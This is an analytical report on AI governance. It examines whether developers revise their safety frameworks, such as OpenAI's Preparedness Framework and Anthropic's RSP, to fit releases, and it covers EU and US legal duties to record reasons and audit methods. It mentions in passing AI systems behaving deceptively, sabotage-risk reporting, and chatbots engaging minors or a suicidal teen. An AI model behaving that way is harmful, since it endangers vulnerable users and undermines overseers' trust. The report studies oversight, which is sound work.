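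Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He said Meta prohibited such conversations with minors, but acknowledged that it had enforced the ban inconsistently.

If Stone was right, Meta had a policy that banned these conversations and a working document that allowed them. The working document is more likely to have influenced training, because Meta wrote it for the people who did the training. A reader who had seen only the policy would have been misled, even if every senior manager believed in it. However, the document said its standards didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. It set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, so it is weaker evidence of how Meta wanted its chatbots to behave. Deleting a passage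 changes the instructions for future work, but it doesn't retrain a model that has already learned from it.

A lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on changes to the company's published rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. In an amended complaint in October, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before his death. They say that guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss these subjects, while the Model Spec of May 2024 required it to stay in the conversation, let users feel heard and encourage them to seek help. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed these subjects from its list of prohibited content and instructed the model only to take care in risky situations. The family claims OpenAI made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT.

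OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a court filing in November 2025, it attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT that broke its terms of use, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither point explains why the company changed the text.

The edits between published versions are easy to check, but the motive for them is not. OpenAI could defend the 2024 wording on its merits, because a chatbot that abruptly stops talking to someone in distress may leave them worse off. That argument could be sound even if the company mainly wanted people to keep chatting. Showing that the new rule was bad would not prove the family's allegation either.

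The family's argument also assumes that the Model Spec directed the model's behaviour. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond with supportive language to people who want to hurt themselves and to steer them towards help. If so, this part of the May 2024 text described something the models had been learning for more than a year, and the decision to move away from refusals dates from 2023 or earlier. The internal guidelines and training data from that period would show whether this is true, and the messages of the people who approved the change might show their reasons.

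## Do safety frameworks decide releases, or are they revised to fit them?

A developer publishes its safety framework before it knows which models the rules will affect, so a framework should be harder to use for rationalization than a system card. But the developer can revise the framework. If it changes a rule shortly before a release, the final text won't show whether the rule influenced the decision or was changed to fit it. The best evidence is a count of how developers have revised their frameworks, and a few cases where the order of events is known.

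### A rule with its consequence attached

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if it needs time to add them. To work, a commitment therefore needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a consequence if it has.

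Suppose the company with the chatbot filter had published such a rule in January. Under the rule, the company won't release a model that can seriously help a novice make a biological weapon until the filter catches at least 99 of 100 harmful test requests. In March, tests show that the new model can give this help and that the filter, with its threshold at 0.6, catches 94. The company now has to lower the threshold, retrain the filter, postpone the release or change the rule.

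Safety frameworks are the field's clearest attempt to give reasons before a decision, because the company commits in advance to what it will do if a test goes badly. Outsiders normally have to guess what the company would have done when they ask whether a stated reason affected its decision. If the company then does something against its interests, such as postponing the release, outsiders have good evidence that the rule mattered. They learn much less if the model passes and the company releases it, since the company wanted to release it anyway.

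There is some evidence that a framework can change what a company does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers prioritised filters against biological weapons largely because they were under pressure from the company's policy to make its models resist jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so robust without something like the policy. He also recalls colleagues pointing out that they would have to explain any change to the filters in the next public report. Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort. His examples concern the safeguards Anthropic built and don't show that the policy ever stopped a release.

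### Counting the changes that developers don't mention

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. The commitments ranged in strength from "must" to "may".

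A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, the strength of the obligation, what the developer would disclose, or the consequences of a result. For example, changing a review from every six months to every twelve is material, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change was announced if that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or the substance. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

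- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In its account of the revision, it announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57% (24 of 42) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced ones, and 24% (10 of 42) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

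Developers published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account of them, so there is no rate for those four.

| Type of change | Number | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

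Developers left weakenings undisclosed more often than strengthenings, but mainly under the strict standard. They usually mentioned the general area of a weakening and left readers to find the change itself. For instance, Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 the company removed that figure, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more direct about an unflattering change, writing in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

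Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The share falls to just under half of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. Developers therefore mostly loosened the existing commitments they changed, but this doesn't show that their frameworks became weaker overall.

The study's main limitation is that only Zhu coded the changes independently of a language model. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other runs and versions of Claude served as checks. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.6,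 below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The strict rate seems fairly robust to this problem, because it was 67% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and 64% afterwards. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count. The strict rate was lower, at 49%, when Zhu counted sections of a document instead of single commitments. Nobody has calculated the same rates for standards in other industries, so it's hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

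Zhu draws no conclusions about motive. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed. A developer can also announce every change and still have made them all to permit a particular release. Only the dates and circumstances of the changes can help show whether that happened.

### OpenAI's launch dates and its revised framework

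OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

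If the report is right, acting on a bad result would have meant changing a launch date that everyone at OpenAI already knew. OpenAI might have done so, but GPT-4o's results did not require it to hold the model back, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework could have stopped the launch.

OpenAI replaced this framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. One of the twelve changes it listed allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI's reason was that such a release could change the overall risk, and it promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. One objection is that OpenAI could lower its safeguards to match those of its least careful competitor.

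Two of the silent changes Zhu found are at least as important. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. OpenAI also added a footnote under which modified versions of a model would ordinarily need no further safety measures if the original was below the High level.

The timing raises the question of whether OpenAI wrote the new rules with o3 in mind. OpenAI didn't need the clause about competitors to release o3, because it judged the model to be below the High level in every category it tracked. It is harder to establish whether the old framework would have required more testing of o3 or more outside access to it. OpenAI could have answered this by reporting what each version required.

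In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was introducing safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The earlier review lets objections affect the decision before OpenAI has a public launch date to defend.

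A safety case still has a weakness as a record of reasons, because its author knows which conclusion it has to reach. Karnofsky makes a similar point in favour of Anthropic's newer Risk Reports, arguing that a safety case is meant to show that a developer has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report should describe the level of risk, whatever it is. The most convincing evidence that OpenAI's reviews influence decisions would be a safety case that the reviewers rejected, but the review system is only weeks old.

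### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters against misuse and security measures against theft of the model's weights.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements in its ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to be able to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state was behind them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

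Anthropic gave its reasons for the change in a changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unfiltered access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk. On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the new safeguards as a precaution, since the company was not yet sure that Opus 4 needed them.

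Critics thought Anthropic had relaxed a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. They also complained that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, and so couldn't judge whether the change was minor.

Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the timing. The company had last revised the policy only six weeks earlier, on 31 March, and mentioned no discovery since then in its explanation. Karnofsky gave a possible reason in February 2026, when he wrote that some people had believed ASL-3 was supposed to stop even technical staff with authorised access to the weights. He thought this would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having".

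He didn't say that this was why Anthropic changed the standard, but his remark suggests that time was a constraint, much as the May release date was for the chatbot filter. Anthropic doesn't mention this constraint in its changelog. The public record doesn't show whether the company would have failed the old standard on 22 May, or what it would have done if so. It might have delayed Opus 4 or argued that the model didn't need ASL-3 after all.

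Anthropic had abandoned another commitment before the launch. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without doing so. In the changelog entry for 31 March, as reprinted in 2026, Anthropic explains that it dropped a promise of this kind because capability thresholds don't fall neatly into levels. Its website's summary of the same revision mentions the new promise, to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not that this replaced an earlier one.

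### The end of the pause pledge

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It now recommends strong protections for the whole industry, but promises to adopt only some of them regardless of what its competitors do.

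The pledge had never been absolute. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had also already loosened part of the pledge. In 2023 it committed to pause or delay whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures, but in October 2024 it replaced that commitment, for models that needed ASL-3, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment.

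Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 change was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky also gave a less flattering reason. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged the company, so he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he expected risk assessments to be more honest if a bad finding no longer had such drastic consequences.

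Critics saw the change as a broken promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely shared this view. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a developer hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes and had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Commenters also pointed out that people defending the change stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success.

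Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguards, and they thought it better to admit to a constraint than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honour. They still worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause.

Karnofsky had been arguing for this change for about a year, and Anthropic didn't make it days before a release that the old rule would have blocked. He thought waiting until the last possible moment would look worse. But he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without a pause or something close to it, and he didn't think a pause would be a good idea. On this account, Anthropic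 changed the rule because it expected the rule to require something it didn't want to do. The stated reason may be entirely accurate, but it implies that the old rule wasn't going to decide whether Anthropic paused.

One part of the rewrite concerned a threshold that Anthropic had just applied to a new model. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to write a formal case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. On the same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the work that the old threshold would have required. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. The public record doesn't show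 whether it did so because the threshold was badly designed or because the next model would probably cross it.

Anthropic's published explanation for the whole rewrite was candid about why the policy changed and, at more than 14,000 words, was the longest in Zhu's study. But it left out 58 of the 86 material changes under the study's strict standard, and 27 under the lenient one.

### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

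The higher threshold that Anthropic kept concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one year. In April it clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

On 8 July the company revised the definition again. Under the new version, the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall rate of progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI's help. The company reasoned that a steady rate might just continue, whereas the threshold was supposed to identify the start of a dramatic acceleration. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

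In August, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that explained the updated threshold. METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, assessed the report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold's definition only a week before that date, and outsiders can't tell whether the models would have crossed the threshold as it stood in June.

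METR published its review on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) quotes both documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and points out that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

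Anthropic had drawn this distinction before the prospectus, writing in July that it would count a doubling that it could "observe or expect". The declaration also gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that the company would report bad news more readily if doing so had less serious consequences. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as better logging of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, but it doesn't automatically require a pause. Anthropic has promised to delay development if necessary in two situations: when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe.

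The declaration has other possible explanations. A prospectus has to warn investors about important risks, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the declaration there, and METR's review had just made the company's earlier position harder to defend. A threshold that depends on expectations is also hard to date, because outsiders can check when a model passed a test but not when Anthropic's leaders began to expect faster progress. They may have reached that view in November or months earlier.

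### Learning from experience or fitting the rule

Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits and that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He has a point, because the developers wrote their early frameworks for models that didn't exist yet. A company that kept every early rule would waste effort on tests that no longer measured anything useful and might neglect better protections.

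Anthropic originally had to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days. Learning is a more plausible explanation for the change than the missed deadline, because the breach was trivial, Anthropic reported it voluntarily, and the reason it gave came from experience with the rule.

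The direction of the changes doesn't clearly show whether developers are learning or revising their frameworks to fit releases. A developer that was learning would probably tighten some rules against its own interest, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026, when it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. But if the early promises were too ambitious, as Karnofsky now thinks Anthropic's were, a developer that was learning would mostly loosen them. Zhu's finding that 75% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings is what one would expect under either explanation.

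A more useful question is whether the old and new rules would have led to different decisions. Suppose the company with the chatbot filter lowers its requirement in April, from catching 99 harmful requests in 100 to catching 90. If it then releases a filter that catches 99, the change made no difference to that release. If it releases one that catches 94, the old rule would have stopped it, and the company needs a good explanation of what it learned between January and April. New test data showing that the other requests were harmless would be a good explanation. An argument the company could have made just as easily in January would be much weaker, especially if the release was only a few weeks away.

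A series of small revisions can hide a large change, because each new version becomes the baseline for the next. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that developers act on the commitments they would have made several years ago. Its example is a hypothetical rule from 2020 that developers would pause if an AI system behaved deceptively, which some systems have since done. Developers' published commitments are a firmer baseline, because people can disagree endlessly about what a developer would have written in 2020. Anthropic could report how each new model would fare under its 2023 policy as well as its current one, and explain any difference.

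## What reasons does the law require developers to record, and by when?

Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to record reasons for some of their decisions. Developers can't change the legal deadlines, though they can revise their own safety frameworks at any time. Most of the deadlines depend on when a product goes on sale, not on when the company made the decision. Some of the most demanding duties don't apply yet. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

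| Duty | Reason to record | Deadline | Who can read it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Rationale for key design choices | Before the system goes on the market | Authorities and official assessors | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, exemption assessment | Why a listed system is not high-risk | Before the system goes on the market | National authorities, on request | No, from December 2027 |
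| EU Code of Practice | Why a model's risks are acceptable | By the model's release | The EU's AI Office | Yes, for companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Why a safety framework changed | 30 days after the change | Everyone | Yes |
| EU and UK data protection law | Why risky processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate | Before the processing | Regulators | Yes |

### Design reasons under the EU AI Act

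The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems and sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date.

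Annex IV requires the provider to document its key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. This is a much more direct demand for reasons than in model card templates, which mostly call only for facts.

The deadline is still weak. Suppose the company behind the chatbot also makes a tool that ranks job applicants. In March, its engineers decide the tool should ignore employment gaps because the data on gaps is full of errors and they have no time to clean it. In May, a compliance officer who wasn't present for the decision writes that the tool ignores gaps to avoid penalising parents. If the tool goes on sale in June, the company has met the deadline with a reason that played no part in the decision.

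Annex IV requires the responsible staff to date and sign every test report, but not the design rationale. The documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, so its writer knows the conclusion in advance, as with a safety case. Because the provider has to keep the text up to date, a newer rationale may replace an older one, and the provider must describe relevant changes to the system but not changes to the rationale. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but the public has no right to read it.

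The duty was scheduled to apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 August 2026. In July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. EU lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The transitional rules will let some providers record their rationales long after making the decisions. A system already on the market when the duty begins is exempt until the provider significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the company launches its ranking tool in mid-2027 and redesigns it in 2030, it may not have to explain its choice about employment gaps until about three years after making it. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, and what they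 must explain will depend largely on whether that form keeps the question about rationale.

### Explaining why a system is exempt

A provider can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions in Article 6. One condition is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, which might include putting CVs into a standard format. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

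The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system, and give that documentation to national authorities if they ask for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for an explanation of which condition applies, why it applies, and why the system doesn't profile anyone.

This deadline suits the decision better than the deadline for design choices does. The provider can give up the exemption at any point before launch, so an assessment written by then could still change the outcome. But a provider might decide to avoid the high-risk duties because they are expensive, and then pick the most plausible of the four conditions.

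The company's motive may matter in such a case because, according to the draft guidelines, authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system "to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A well-argued assessment wouldn't show that the provider acted in good faith, so an authority that suspected circumvention would want other evidence, such as emails about the cost of compliance.

The public will see much less. Providers have to enter exempt systems in an EU database, and Statewatch's *Annex II* records that the original entry included "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. The Omnibus deleted that requirement. Under the amended Annex VIII, the provider names only the condition it relies on, so someone who looks up the CV tool will learn that the company considers its task narrow and procedural, but not why. EU lawmakers wanted to reduce paperwork, but they kept the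 duty to write the full assessment.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Omnibus didn't suspend or defer these duties, according to the law firm Steptoe. Providers must document their reasons for key design choices and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

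The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption that it complies.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must send the AI Office their safety framework and each update to it. When they release one of the most capable models, they must also report why they consider its risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. They must describe how they decided to go ahead with the release, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

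That description comes closer to operative reasons than anything else in these rules. In the filter case, an honest description would mention the May release date. But the company could describe only its procedure, such as which committee met and approved the release, without revealing what persuaded the members. The AI Office could ask for more, but the Code doesn't require the company to publish the full report.

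### Thirty days to explain a change

California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025). If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

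This justification is public, unlike the European files. But the law doesn't define "material change" (DLA Piper, 2025), so developers have to judge for themselves whether they must publish one.

The justification can also come too late to affect the decision or the release. Suppose the company with the chatbot filter lowers its required catch rate on 1 April, and on 10 April releases a model that the old rule would have blocked. It has until 1 May to publish and explain the new rule. By then customers have used the model for three weeks, and the person writing the explanation knows how the release went. A court might disregard a federal agency's reasons if the agency gave them this late, but the company would still meet SB 53's deadline.

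SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. This could cover a false claim that a developer had met its old standard. A false account of why the developer changed the standard would be harder to prove, and the ban may not cover it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking California's law in many respects. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit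 is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's financial regulator will also have broad powers to write rules under the Act, so it may be able to demand earlier or more detailed explanations without new legislation. However, both states' laws could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) cites an executive order from President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard".

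### Data protection regulators and the date of a justification

Data protection regulators have already tried to enforce rules about when a justification must exist. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version, before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the impact. In the assessment, it must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate and how it will deal with the risks. The organisation also needs one of six legal bases for the processing, such as people's consent or its own legitimate interests.

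Snap wrote an impact assessment before it launched My AI, a chatbot inside the Snapchat app, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to other users that April. In October 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that the assessment hadn't dealt adequately with the risks, particularly to children. Snap revised it, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without ordering further action, because it was satisfied with a version from November 2023.

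Snap completed the November assessment nine months after the first launch, so it can't have influenced the decision to launch, though it may have made the chatbot safer from then on. The ICO made Snap improve its justification while people continued to use the product.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was stricter about dates. On 2 February 2023 it blocked Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company hadn't identified a legal basis for its data processing by the day of the block. On that approach, a company can't fix the omission by naming a good legal basis later.

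The Garante took a similar view of OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, OpenAI told the regulator that it relied on legitimate interests to train its models on personal data. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case is therefore evidence of how the Garante interpreted the timing rule, but not of whether courts will uphold that interpretation.

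A regulator can enforce this kind of rule without knowing anyone's motives, because it only has to establish whether the justification existed on a certain date. But "legitimate interests" is a legal category and rarely a company's actual reason for building a chatbot. A company could identify its legal basis years before launch without recording its actual reasons.

A narrower rule in the Omnibus requires more, because companies must explain why they rejected an alternative. It lets them use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in AI systems if they meet six conditions. One condition is that they record why using this data was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have worked. Companies must meet the conditions "in order for such processing to occur", which implies that they must record the reasons before they use the data. But the records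 must show why the processing "was strictly necessary", and the past tense leaves some doubt about the timing.

### Going beyond the document

A regulator that doubts a stated reason can sometimes investigate. The Omnibus gives the AI Office powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can request information, carry out inspections and require explanations during them. It can fine companies for misleading replies to its requests, and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to give correct or complete answers.

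If the company built its ranking tool on its own chatbot model, the AI Office might use these powers to ask the engineers why the tool ignores employment gaps. Their answers and messages from March would probably contradict the compliance officer's account. The Office would have some basis for objecting to that account, because "the rationale and assumptions made" in Annex IV most naturally means the ones the engineers actually used. Nobody can test this reading in a case until the duty applies.

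### A justification or a list of changes?

Zhu argues that California and the EU require the wrong document when a developer revises its safety framework. Both require the developer to justify the revision, but not to identify each commitment that changed. A developer can explain its main changes thoughtfully and accurately without mentioning the others, which is how many of the silent revisions in Zhu's study came about.

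A list of changes is also easier to check than a statement of motives, because comparing two versions of a framework can reveal a change the developer left off the list, but not a motive it left out. Anthropic has published redlines, which are marked-up comparisons, for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic fully announced only three of them in its other accounts of the revision. However, redlines mark every edit without distinguishing the important ones.

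But readers can't judge a change from a list alone. If the company reports only that it lowered its required catch rate, they won't know whether it had new test data or ran out of time. Software can also find the changes between two documents in seconds, so one could argue that the law should focus on the reasons, which only the developer can supply.

That argument assumes readers can get both versions. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't verify the changes the changelog describes.

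Legislators could require both a list of changes and the reasons for them. Zhu wants to add a list to the existing duties, and in its compliance framework, Anthropic already promises a changelog with justifications. Vague explanations would be easier to notice if each change had a reason beside it. For example, a company that deleted a number from a threshold would have to explain that deletion, and "we sharpened our definitions" would be clearly inadequate.

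If legislators added only one duty, requiring developers to keep every old version public would probably help most, because outsiders could then make the list themselves. Critics would have a chance to influence the revision only if the developer also published the proposed change and its reasons before the new version took effect.

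## How can an auditor detect a reason supplied afterwards?

Outsiders can compare published versions of a document to see what a company changed, but finding out why usually takes evidence from inside the company. Auditors have little experience checking AI developers' reasons, but accountants, medical researchers, drug inspectors and employment courts have dealt with similar problems for much longer, and an AI auditor can borrow methods from all of them.

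### Accounting: closing the file

An accountant who audits a company's books keeps a file of the tests performed and the evidence for each conclusion. If a conclusion later looks wrong, the accountant has a motive to make the file look better. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, limits such changes by setting a date on which the file closes.

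Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, auditors must finish their tests and gather their evidence before they release their report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45. The shorter limit applied first to the largest firms, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to other firms a year later. After the file closes, nobody may remove anything from it. Auditors may still add documents, including late explanations, but each addition must show the date it was added, who prepared it and why they added it.

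Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions, along with records of how the team resolved disagreements. An AI developer following the same rule would keep test results that counted against a release and objections from engineers who wanted to delay it.

If a file doesn't show that the auditor did the necessary work, the auditor needs persuasive evidence from elsewhere. "Oral explanation alone" isn't enough, although it can clarify written evidence. In notes published with the original standard in 2004, the PCAOB explained that it is very difficult to reconstruct work months or years later, because staff leave and memories fade. It had considered presuming that undocumented work hadn't happened unless the auditor could prove otherwise. It dropped that wording after commenters worried about the effect on lawsuits, but kept the requirement for evidence.

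The standard generally doesn't require accountants to keep superseded drafts, or notes on those drafts that reflect preliminary thinking, unless they contain information that conflicts with the final conclusions. This is sensible for checking whether the evidence supports a conclusion. But those drafts may be the most useful record of where a stated reason came from, so an AI auditor should ask for more than an accountant's file would contain.

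A closing date also doesn't help if people tamper with the file afterwards. In June 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work. Former staff had obtained confidential information about which of the firm's audits the PCAOB would inspect, and used it to revise work before the inspectors arrived. Someone auditing an AI developer should therefore avoid revealing in advance which decisions they will examine, and should copy the records before telling the developer.

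### Medicine: comparing the plan with the report

Researchers who run a clinical trial normally register the outcomes they plan to measure before they start. Anyone can later compare the registered outcomes with those in the published paper. The COMPare project (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. As Brandes notes, 58 of the 67 had discrepancies that needed correcting. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes specified in advance, and added about five outcomes per trial without declaring them.

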